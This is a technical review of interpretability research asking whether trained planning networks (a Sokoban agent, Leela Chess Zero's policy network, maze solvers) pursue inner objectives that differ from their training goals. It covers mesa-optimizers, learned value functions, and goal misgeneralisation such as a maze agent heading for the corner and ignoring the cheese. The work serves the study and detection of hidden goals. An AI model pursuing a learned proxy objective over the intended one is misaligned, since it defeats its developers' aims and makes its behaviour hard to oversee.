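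Bush and colleagues say the same kind of network evaluates its plans, but their observations don't really conflict with those of Taufeeque and colleagues, who also saw the arrows for a box change from one route to another. Bush and colleagues count such a change as evaluation, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues were looking for a comparison between plans, which is closer to what an inner objective needs. A process that repairs broken routes has to detect that a route is blocked, but it can do so without measuring how good a finished plan would be.

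### Pacing

The network sometimes walks in loops without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing" and argue that it gives the network time to plan. An observer might instead conclude from the loops that the network's objective leaves out the penalty for steps, or includes something unrelated to boxes.

They collected 13,702 loops on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when a mistake can do the most damage. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. They also held the network still when it was about to walk a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then took the same path as before for 30 steps or more. *Pacing Outside the Box*, which contains only behavioural tests, reports that 82.39% of loops disappeared with this kind of substitution.

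The decoded plans also fit this explanation. On hard levels, the box-direction probe scored 51.1 at the start of a loop, compared with 68.1 at matching moments in other episodes, so the network was looping when its plan was poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 elsewhere.

The original network could not stand still, so as a further test the researchers trained new ones that could, for 800 million steps each. In the reward, every move carried a penalty of 0.1, and standing still (a "no-op") carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. If the loops were a way to stall, a smaller no-op penalty should make the networks stand still more and loop less, without changing the total time spent stalling by much. The results roughly matched this prediction. Networks with smaller no-op penalties used more no-ops, while the total number of steps spent in loops or standing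 still stayed about the same. Some loops remained, and these may have been accidental.

The training reward can explain behaviour that seems at odds with it, without assuming that the network has a second objective. A four-step loop reduces the reward by 0.4, whereas a push that makes the level unsolvable loses the bonus of 10 for finishing. A network that needs more time to find a good plan can therefore get a higher total reward by pacing.

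The experiment shows what training rewards, which is not quite the same as what the trained network computes. Each network was trained with its own penalty for standing still, and the board didn't show that penalty. Training could have instilled a habit of waiting that suits the penalty without the network representing the penalty anywhere. The network also doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop scored 31.0, not far above the 12.8 from always predicting yes.

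Taufeeque and colleagues describe another oddity, which occurs rarely. In one level, the agent puts a box on a target, takes it off, puts a second box there instead, and repeats this indefinitely. This could mislead an observer into thinking that the agent's objective is to push boxes onto that particular target. The researchers compare the behaviour to a known weakness of planners that work on one subgoal at a time and undo one while achieving another.

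### Would another objective give the same results?

Suppose that the network trained by Taufeeque and colleagues instead had the objective of getting boxes onto tiles of the target's colour. Thinking time would help just as much, because reaching the tiles takes the same foresight. The probes would decode the same arrows, and editing the arrows would divert the boxes in the same way. The network would still pace, since a better plan is as useful for this objective as for the trained one. The value probes wouldn't distinguish the two objectives, because their training labels came from the critic, which learned to estimate the training reward whatever the plans were for. The researchers also tested the network on larger levels, some with more than four boxes. These tests show that the planning extends beyond the training boards, but they don't distinguish the objectives either, because the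 targets keep their usual colour.

Bush and colleagues' network receives codes instead of colours, which rules out a rival explanation based on colour. Another possibility is that the agent has a short-sighted objective of getting the next box onto a target as soon as possible. This would explain why it fails every Cutoff level without extra thinking steps. But with extra steps it solves the vast majority of these levels, which requires first pushing a box away from the target beside it. An agent with the short-sighted objective would push the box straight in, however long it had to think. Bush and colleagues designed the levels to study computation, but this result is also evidence about the agent's objective.

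The levels with two routes are only weak evidence about whether the agent's objective includes a penalty for each step. The agent normally takes the short route, but tie-breaking or discounting could lead an agent without that penalty to do the same.

Neither group tested its network on levels built to separate the trained goal from another goal that fits the training levels equally well. For the network that receives images, it would be easy to make levels where the targets have a new colour and some of the floor has their old one. If the plan decoder's arrows led from the boxes to that floor, they would be evidence that the network follows colour, even if the agent played too badly to get any box there.

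## Sokoban: does the network have its own value function?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked inside the Sokoban network for a number that ranked its plans and didn't find one. Four of them later traced how the network's weights build a plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned value function differs from the training reward. This is the strongest published claim to have located a learned planner's inner objective.

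A value function normally estimates future reward, as the critic does. The researchers instead use the term for the numbers that determine which of several routes for a box the network keeps.

### Path channels

Each layer of the network has 32 activations for every square of the board. A channel is one of these activations taken across all the squares, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and sorted them by what they seem to represent. They also tested several groups of channels by editing them to change the agent's next action.

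| Channels | Number | What they represent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Mixtures of two or more directions | – |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, marked on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, copied to the whole board | 99.7% |
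| Entities | 8 | Mainly the squares with targets | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear | – |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. Together they hold the map of arrows that probes had already decoded. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later direction, which moves to a short-term channel after the first box has passed.

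An edit counts as successful if it makes the agent take any alternative action, so the 86.3% for box movement should be compared with the earlier probe's best-case rate of 82.5%. The agent-movement channels did worse partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude moments when it was pushing one.

Another test removed the longer memory of a group of channels by replacing their activations with those the network would compute from the previous image alone, starting from a blank state. The channels could still do their immediate work, but they lost anything carried over from before that image. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since doing it to a random 37 of the path channels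 cut the rate by 41.3%.

### One box with two equal routes

Suppose a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down and then right, or right and then down. Some of the network's kernels, the small grids of weights it applies at every square, respond to boxes and targets. When the first image arrives, these kernels start both routes by activating squares that lead away from the box and squares that lead up to the target. On the box's own square, the box-down and box-right channels have similar activations, so the network briefly holds two plans for the same box.

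Other kernels extend the arrows into chains. A right arrow activates the box-right channel one square further right in a chain growing forward from the box, and one square further left in a chain growing backward from the target. Some kernels let a chain turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, but their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so chains turn mainly where they can't continue straight. Negative contributions at walls, targets and boxes stop chains from growing too far. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model because they encode where a push takes a box.

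The directions also compete on each square, in what the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Each direction's short-term channels reinforce themselves and inhibit those for the other directions. By the end of training, the average weight from a direction to itself was about 0.5, and the average weight between different directions was about −0.2. In a simplified version with two directions and no other inputs, one round of competition gives

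down′ = 0.5 · down − 0.2 · right

right′ = 0.5 · right − 0.2 · down

If down starts at 1.0 and right at 0.9, they become 0.32 and 0.25 after one round, and 0.11 and 0.06 after two. Down's lead over right grows from 11% to about 80%. In the real network, further inputs keep the stronger direction active while the other fades.

In the level with two equal routes, only the down route stayed active, because the down channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the right channels do. When the researchers removed the competition between the routes by setting the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

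The kernels that extend a route can also remove it. On a 20-by-20 level, a chain growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The second wall produced strong negative activation, which spread back along the chain and weakened the arrows at the junction. The other branch could then grow until it met the chain from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the plan ran through the wall.

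They made the same edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. Forcing that square's activation to be positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to the fact that the short-term channels also use negative activation for other purposes, such as the competition between directions.

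The researchers also used their account to correct a weakness in the network. Activation fades as a chain gets longer, so on large boards a plan may fade out before it reaches the target. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update its memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25. A factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic on a bigger board.

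The main findings also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. All four had path channels for both time ranges and the kernels that extend plans, and most also showed the competition between directions clearly.

### The claim about the value function

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of an activation works like a value. Evidence for and against a route spreads along it, and the direction with the strongest activation survives. For most of the paper they call this an analogue of a value function. In their discussion they go further, describing the network as a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment and referring to "its learned value function".

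They also say that this value function differs from the reward, though they consider the difference benign. Training subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values in the path channels don't capture plan length at all. The network picks whichever route connects to the target first, and its preference for short routes comes entirely from how the kernels extend them.

The paper's wording later became more cautious. When Taufeeque and colleagues published it at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the abstract described "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", but no value function. In their conference slides, they still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

 

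Going down then right brings the same reward as going right then down, but the network activates going down more strongly, so activation strength isn't simply an estimate of reward. The network also compares directions square by square, separately for each box, rather than ranking whole solutions. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when it leaves one box and moves another.

### Making the network take the longer route

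Taufeeque and colleagues tested the missing step cost directly on one constructed level, where a box can reach its target by a route of length 13 on the left or one of length 7 on the right. They wrote most of both routes into the network's memory before it started, leaving each two squares short of the target. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with more activation and suppressed the shorter one. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short instead, the shorter one won.

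Six extra pushes add 0.6 in step penalties, ignoring any difference in walking distance. A network that compared the finished routes by reward would have taken the shorter one both times. The researchers conclude that in this case the network really values a valid plan that is close to completion, and that it usually appears to value short plans because arrows spread one square per operation.

When the gaps were equal, the strength of the activation decided which route won, so "the first route to connect wins" doesn't quite describe the result. In ordinary play, strength may partly reflect a route's length, because activation fades as a chain grows. The test bypassed that process by writing the routes into memory. It still shows that a large difference in length does not always affect which route wins.

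### A different objective or a shortcut?

One reading is that the network's inner objective is to connect boxes to targets with no penalty for steps, which differs from the training objective. The growth of the arrows would then break ties between solutions, so the decoded plans would usually still be short.

But a system can pursue short routes without measuring them. Breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest path through a maze, spreads outward from the start one square at a time until it reaches the exit. It never compares the lengths of finished routes, yet the first one to reach the exit is always among the shortest. If it started from a half-finished search in which a long route was nearly complete, it could return that route, much as the Sokoban network did. On this reading, the network pursues the trained objective by a method that normally finds short routes without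 comparing their lengths, and the researchers' test stopped that method from working.

The shortcut is approximate, because the reward penalizes the agent's steps rather than the distance a box travels. Chains also extend more strongly in straight lines than around corners. But this bias partly fits the reward, since the agent needs at least two extra steps to walk around a box and push it in a new direction.

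The shortcut reading seems more likely. Arrows that spread square by square already favour short routes, so learning a separate count of steps would have helped little. The step penalty also seems to affect other parts of the network. The critic's estimate closely follows the number of steps remaining, and networks stood still more often when trained with a smaller penalty for it. The longer-route test can't distinguish between the two readings, because both predict its result.

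A better test would use ordinary levels, with no edits to memory, in which the shorter route for the box takes the agent more steps. Suppose one route takes five pushes, but the agent must first walk twelve steps to get behind the box. Another takes eight pushes, and the agent is already in position. If the rest of the level is the same either way, the first route takes 17 steps and the second takes 8. A network that follows whichever box route connects first should tend to choose the five-push route, whereas one that accounts for total steps should choose the eight-push route.

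Choosing the longer route once could just be a mistake, so researchers should also give the network extra thinking time. If it then switches to the shorter route, some part of it tracks the step penalty and can correct its first choice. If it keeps choosing the longer route across many such levels, an objective without the step penalty describes its behavior better.

Retraining the network could show why it lacks a term for the step penalty. Researchers could add floor tiles of a distinct colour that carry a larger penalty, so that the fastest-growing route often wouldn't have the smallest total penalty. If the path channels learned to carry weaker activation across those tiles, that would suggest the original network lacks the term because it didn't need one. This would be evidence about what training produces, and only indirectly about the existing network's objective.

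### Where the targets enter the computation

The eight entity channels mostly mark targets, although some also respond to boxes or the agent. They largely describe the current board. Predictions from each square's current contents alone had a correlation of 70.7% with the entity channels' activations, compared with 20.8% for the box-movement channels.

Targets affect the plan in two ways. Kernels that read the image start chains leading back from targets, and the target channels help stop arrows from running past them. In their notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues record that removing one target-marking channel changed 18 of 20 levels. Targets matter even though the entity channels are among the 37 whose longer memory the network could lose with little harm. Targets are visible in every image, so the network doesn't have to remember them.

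This wiring is evidence against some rival objectives, even without special test levels. For example, walls produce negative activation and stop the chains, but we would expect chains to start at walls if the network's objective were to put boxes against them.

The network's wiring doesn't rule out an objective based on colour. Targets are red in this version of the game, and the kernels that detect them work directly on the image's colour values. A network that aims for targets and one that aims for red squares could have the same detectors, with chains starting from the same squares. The detectors therefore show where the goal enters the computation but give no evidence that it differs from the trained goal. Editing them to mark a bare square could produce a planner with a shifted target, which could be used to test methods for detecting a changed goal.

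The 21 unlabelled channels could also influence the choice of route, since any channel can favour a route by adding activation to it. The researchers believe that these channels affect actions only through the short-term path channels and matter more on difficult levels. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changed the chosen plan in ways that didn't match the best solution. A full description of what the network optimizes would have to include whatever causes those changes.

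### The earlier doubt about search

Taufeeque and colleagues have changed their minds about whether the network searches. In an early version of their 2024 paper, they said the evidence strongly suggested a search algorithm, although they couldn't rule out rules of thumb that work over several steps. In a May 2025 version, they concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. FAR AI had called the network a mesa-optimizer when it announced the work.

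One reason for the doubt was that the researchers couldn't find several plans represented at once, or a mechanism for choosing between them. The path channels provide evidence of both. The earlier probes were poorly suited to finding either, because they were trained to predict what the agent eventually did, so a route that the network considered and dropped would count as an error. The value probes were trained to predict the critic's output, which needn't reflect the strength of competing routes.

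The group earlier defined search as choosing between plans by their predicted outcomes, and the new evidence doesn't fully meet that definition. The network does use some information about outcomes, since a route that runs into a wall loses activation. But in the level with two equal routes, the network settled the direction on the box's square while the arrows were still extending. In the longer-route test, it kept the worse of two completed routes.

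Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer also depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues define one in their slides as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer. The Sokoban network fits that description fairly well. Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective, and the nearest candidates in this network are the target detectors and the competition between directions. Together they favour routes that join boxes to targets, which the training reward also favours.

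## Chess: look-ahead towards a win that the rules define

The rules of chess define the goal as clearly as the targets do in Sokoban. A player wins by giving checkmate. Researchers have found evidence that the neural network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine, looks several moves ahead towards that goal. But the part of the network that chooses moves learned to predict which moves a search program would favour, and it never received a reward for winning.

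### How Leela learns

Leela recreates AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. Training begins with random weights and the rules of the game, according to Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 training* (2018). The network plays against itself, at first almost at random, but every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Training then adjusts the weights to better predict the best moves and the winners.

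The network has two main outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Both guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. According to Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

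Here Q is the average result the search has found after the move, and P is the policy head's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the sum of N over all moves in the position, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The search therefore favours moves that have worked well and moves that the policy head recommends but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the value head scores it. If the position is checkmate or a draw by rule, the search scores it exactly, without the network. After the search, the engine plays the move it tried most often.

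The visit counts are also the policy head's training target. If π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the policy head's probability for that move, training minimises

−Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

This loss is smallest when p matches π. The value head learns to predict the result of the game.

The network in the studies below has 15 layers and about 100 million weights. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network learned from the searches of an earlier model. *Chessformer* (2026) describes training newer networks on a fixed set of games that Leela played against itself. Early experiments suggested that the strength of the search used to generate the games matters far more than the type of network that guides that search.

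### Winning and predicting

Checkmate is the goal of the whole system because the rules decide each game and score the final positions in the search. The policy head is trained to predict the share of search visits each move receives, whether or not the move wins. Suppose a position contains a forced mate, and the search gives the mating move 930 of its 1,000 visits. The loss is lowest if the policy head gives that move a probability of 93%, and 99% would be worse.

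As well as favoring wins, Leela's search can give shorter wins a small bonus, using a third output of the network that predicts how many moves remain. Sandmann and colleagues list such a bonus in the settings for this network's training games. It works rather like the step penalty in Sokoban.

At least three objectives therefore fit strong play: winning, winning quickly and predicting the search. Looking ahead would help a network with all three, including the last, because the search also looks ahead. Chess variants with other win conditions could distinguish some of these objectives, but the experiments below all use standard chess.

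To separate winning from predicting in standard chess, a researcher would need positions where the search gets the move wrong, and these seem to be rare. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on 32,249 puzzles, each with one clearly best first move, and the search gave that move the most visits in all but 49. Most of those 49 don't help, because the value head rated the position after the right move as losing, and a network that aimed to win but made the same misjudgement would avoid the move too.

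### Three tests for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues produced the first evidence of look-ahead in Leela. They studied its policy network without the search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network would also store information about a future move on the squares involved in that move.

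The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 in which look-ahead seemed likely to matter. Leela had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, and a much weaker network had to give each of them no more than 10%. In one example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

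Their first test was activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the solution for Leela but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original board, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55.

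The second test involved attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The researchers removed this connection by setting one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

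They also found 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. This should hide what the piece could do from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

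Together, the tests are good evidence that the network looks ahead in positions chosen to require it. The effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the special connection in attention head L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

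The choice of puzzles limits what the tests can reveal about any objective Leela has. The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because otherwise they wouldn't know which future moves to look for. This was sensible, but it removed every position in which Leela didn't play the winning move, and those positions are the most likely to reveal an objective other than winning.

### Longer lines and alternatives

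Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied similar tests to longer lines. In most types of puzzle, patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move. Probes also predicted the seventh move's landing square better than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low. Seven moves seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

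Cruz also collected 609 positions with two roughly equally good first moves, to which Leela gave similar probabilities. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. The lines therefore seem to compete, as the routes for a box do in the Sokoban network, and a line's later moves affect which line Leela chooses. This partly resembles search, but Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The results also don't identify the criterion Leela uses to choose between lines.

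The network seems to treat checkmate specially. Head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in mate, while head L12H17 is more active in lines that don't. A network that only predicts the search would also need to recognise mates, because the search scores them exactly, so this special treatment need not be a representation of the goal.

Cruz also noticed that L12H12 carries information along the best line even in some puzzles where Leela doesn't play that line's first move. So the network can apparently find a winning line by looking ahead and still not play it.

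### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues investigated thousands of such failures. They adapted a technique called the logit lens, which switches off all the layers after a chosen one and passes the activations to the policy head, to find the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In a tournament between these truncated networks, playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 with no layers to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

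The researchers use the term "forgotten puzzles" for puzzles where the correct move is the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves in a forgotten puzzle a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore finish the winning line if the first move was played for it.

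The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles. In 68.3%, the network chooses a quiet move instead. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of them, and about half of those are mates in two.

The researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed, and it seemed to be working. Patching and cutting connections produced the same patterns as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move's target square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. For the forgotten puzzles, the researchers had to give the probe the correct first move's target square, because the network hadn't chosen that move.

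Showing that look-ahead produced the forgotten solutions is harder. Earlier layers favour aggressive moves, and the solutions are mostly checks and captures, so a layer could pick the right move without looking ahead. Patching indicated look-ahead in 85.9% of the puzzles that the researchers could test. In 2,068 of these, the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the connection in L12H12 removed it from first place in 29.9% of those puzzles, and also cutting a similar connection in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting a comparable pair of other connections did so in only 7.5%. The solution may depend on look-ahead in more of these puzzles, because information can reach the first move's square by other paths, but the researchers have shown this directly for fewer than half.

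The network usually drops the solution very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move survives the last attention step, but the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, overrides it.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This doesn't show that the network detected the win and still chose another move, because the value head was evaluating the positions after the two moves, whereas the policy head has to choose from the position before them. In that earlier position, the value head puts the chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, compared with 75.6% after the correct move.

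### Steering against safe play

To find out what overrides the solution, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change terms from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. The programmers of this older chess engine wrote separate formulas for features such as king safety and threats. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

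They then tested whether this caution causes the failures. Using 10,000 ordinary positions, they calculated which change to the network's activations makes it favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations the opposite way at the second-to-last layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129, raising its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. The researchers chose the strength of the shift on this set, and the same strength recovered 71.7% of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles.

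Pushes in random directions did much less, so caution seems to contribute to the failures. Besides restoring forgotten solutions, the push let the network solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, presumably because it made the network play more boldly in positions where that works. Some of the effect may come from a tendency to favor captures and checks, although three of the four safety-related terms worked better than such a tendency would predict. The researchers don't know exactly how the network implements its caution. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but tested the causes in only one.

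### When a located algorithm doesn't choose the move

Leela's look-ahead affects its moves less than the Sokoban network's plan affects how it moves the boxes. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting a single connection reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The connection affects the output, but the network would not have played the move either way.

A researcher could therefore find a mating line inside Leela, show that it has a causal effect, and still predict the wrong move. A detector that examined only the look-ahead heads might report that the network aims for checkmate, even in positions where it plays something else. Before researchers treat an algorithm they have found as the source of an objective, they need to check how often it determines the output, including in positions where other parts of the network support a different move.

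### A false alarm about safety

Suppose a detector examines the final layers and finds thousands of positions in which the network passes up a win, usually for a safer move. In most of them, the network overrides the winning move at the same step of its computation, and a single change to the activations reverses most of these failures. Someone using the detector might reasonably conclude that the network's inner objective is to stay safe, even when that means giving up a win.

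Caution looks more like a habit that generally improves the network's play. The final layer, where most of the overrides happen, adds about 600 Elo points. The network also plays sacrifices, which feature in 26% of the puzzles it solves in the general set. Even in forgotten puzzles, it typically gives the correct move a probability of about 16%, so it seems to make risky moves less likely rather than rule them out. Puzzles also exaggerate the problem because they often have bold solutions.

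### Does the training target rule out a different objective?

Sandmann and colleagues considered a simpler explanation for the failures. The policy head learns to imitate the search, so if the search chose safe moves in these positions, the network would only be doing what it was trained to do. They ran the search on every puzzle with the settings used for the training games and compared the resulting targets with the network's output.

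| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of search visits on the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability of the solution, second-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the solution, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Policy loss, second-to-last layer | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Policy loss, final layer | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The search strongly favours the solution in forgotten puzzles, and the final layer usually moves the network further from that target. The researchers conclude that the failure comes from the network, not its training objective.

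This is convincing evidence that the search lacks the network's caution, but it has one gap. The researchers guided the search with the finished network, whereas the training data came from the searches of an earlier model, which may have evaluated some sacrifices differently. This probably matters little for short mates, which the search can score exactly once it reaches them, but it could matter for sacrifices that win only material. Running the search with the earlier model would show whether it does.

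The conclusion also depends on what counts as the training objective. The researchers say that the forgotten positions most likely never occurred in training, so the target they calculated is the one training would have used if those positions had come up. Actual training minimised the average loss over other positions, where caution usually helped. Even across the two sets of puzzles combined, the final layer reduces the average loss from about 1.21 to 0.98. Training probably reinforced the caution that makes the network get the forgotten puzzles wrong.

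A network can pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for even when its training target favours the correct move, as the CoinRun agent did. Sandmann and colleagues show that the search would choose the winning move. This rules out a badly chosen training target, but not a learned objective that puts safety first. The result could even make researchers more likely to conclude wrongly that the network has such an objective, because it removes another explanation for the network's behaviour.

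The value head offers some evidence that the network misjudges these positions. Both heads largely miss the win. If the network foresaw the win but preferred safety, we might expect the value head to give a high chance of winning even though the policy head chose another move. But the value head's estimate may already reflect the policy's cautious move choices. The researchers averaged the value head's estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities, and got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% the value head gives directly.

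Extra search doesn't settle what the policy network aims for either. The full engine finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can search 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it can search 2,048. In Sokoban, extra thinking time can help distinguish a mistake from a preference because the same network does the thinking. Leela's policy network, by contrast, always runs through its 15 layers once, and the extra computation happens in the search around it. That search ranks moves using the value head and the rules, so the improvement mainly shows what the whole engine aims for.

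A more direct test would compare positions that call for equally risky sacrifices but have wins of different lengths. If the network's caution mainly compensates for weak look-ahead, it should miss far fewer wins as they get shorter. If its objective puts safety above winning, it should keep avoiding the sacrifice even when mate is very close. Mates in two make up nearly a quarter of the forgotten puzzles, so the network's caution can outweigh even a short win. Interpreting that figure would require knowing how often the network misses longer wins that involve the same risk.

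## Mazes: a target that shifted, and planning that is unproven

The Sokoban and chess networks show signs of planning, but there is little evidence that they pursue anything other than the trained goal. Researchers have also studied two very different kinds of maze network. One solves mazes by a procedure simple enough to write down, but takes its destination from the input. Researchers know why the other often heads for the wrong place, but nobody has shown that it plans.

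### A network that fills in dead ends

In February 2023, a researcher at FAR.AI trained a small recurrent network on mazes, hoping for a simple example of a learned optimizer. The work led to the group's research on Sokoban. The network receives a picture of a maze with a start and a goal marked, and it must output a picture with the route between them in white and everything else in black. Training compares the output with the correct picture and involves no agent or reward.

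The network applies the same layers over and over. Training stopped it after a random number of rounds, which favored reaching a good answer quickly. The researcher trained it on 9-by-9 mazes and then ran it on a 33-by-33 maze.

These mazes have no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares. Over 40 rounds, the network's output changed in a way that looked like a known method called dead-end filling. In this method, the start and goal are white from the beginning, and dead ends are black. Every other square gets its colour once all but one of its open neighbours have theirs. It turns white if any of those coloured neighbours is white, and black otherwise.

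An example maze has a corridor of seven squares, numbered 1 to 7, with the start at 1 and the goal at 7. A side passage leads from square 3 to square 8, where it forks. One branch ends at square 9, and the other goes through square 10 and ends at square 11.

| Round | Squares that turn white | Squares that turn black |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 7 | 9, 11 |
| 1 | 2, 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | – |

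Square 8 stays uncoloured in round 1 because only one of its three neighbours has a colour. Once square 10 is black too, square 8 turns black. Square 3 then has a white neighbour and a black one, so it turns white and completes the route.

This account of the network is approximate, since the researcher inferred it from the output on one maze without examining the weights or editing anything. Taken literally, the rule would also fail if white reached square 3 from both sides before square 8 turned black, because white would then spread into the side passage. A network that solves such mazes must have some way to prevent or undo this.

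The researcher considered the network technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two squares, but thought it too limited to reveal much about more capable learned optimizers. The network has no destination of its own to discover, since it draws the route to whichever goal is marked in the picture.

It also has no preference between routes. In a maze without loops, "the shortest route", "the route with the fewest turns" and "any route at all" all pick out the same squares. Mazes with loops would separate these objectives, but dead-end filling would leave both ways around a loop open, because neither contains a dead end. We could say only that this network's inner objective is to connect the two marked squares, which the training labels already show.

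### An agent that heads for the corner

The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained does have a destination that isn't marked in its input. The agent is a mouse that sees the whole maze as a small colour image and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes that all had the cheese in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Other agents were trained with the cheese at random places in a larger region around the corner, and they kept the habit until that region was quite large.

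Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined networks from this family. Its fifteen networks were trained in mazes on a 25-by-25 grid, with regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. They all have the same design, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Because researchers set the size of the region themselves, the family offers a known cause of a shifted target, and one that varies in steps. Researchers who find an unexpected target usually have to work out what in training produced it.

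The researchers know where the cheese was in training, but they know less about what the network learned from it. The networks trained with the two smallest regions didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 squares, while the other thirteen sometimes did. Since there is only one network for each region size, what looks like an effect of the region could be a chance difference between training runs.

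The size of the region also changes which objectives fit the training mazes. "Go to the corner" earns the full reward every time with a 1-by-1 region, but with a 5-by-5 region, a mouse that went to the corner and stayed there would often miss the cheese. Both "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right, then to any cheese nearby" would still work in every training maze. A mouse with the second objective might ignore cheese on the far side of the maze, yet go straight to cheese near the corner.

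### When the mouse chooses the cheese

Mini and colleagues focused on the network trained with the 5-by-5 region. From 10,000 random mazes, they kept 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the mouse had to choose between heading to the cheese and heading to the corner. Each of these mazes has a "decision square", where the two routes separate.

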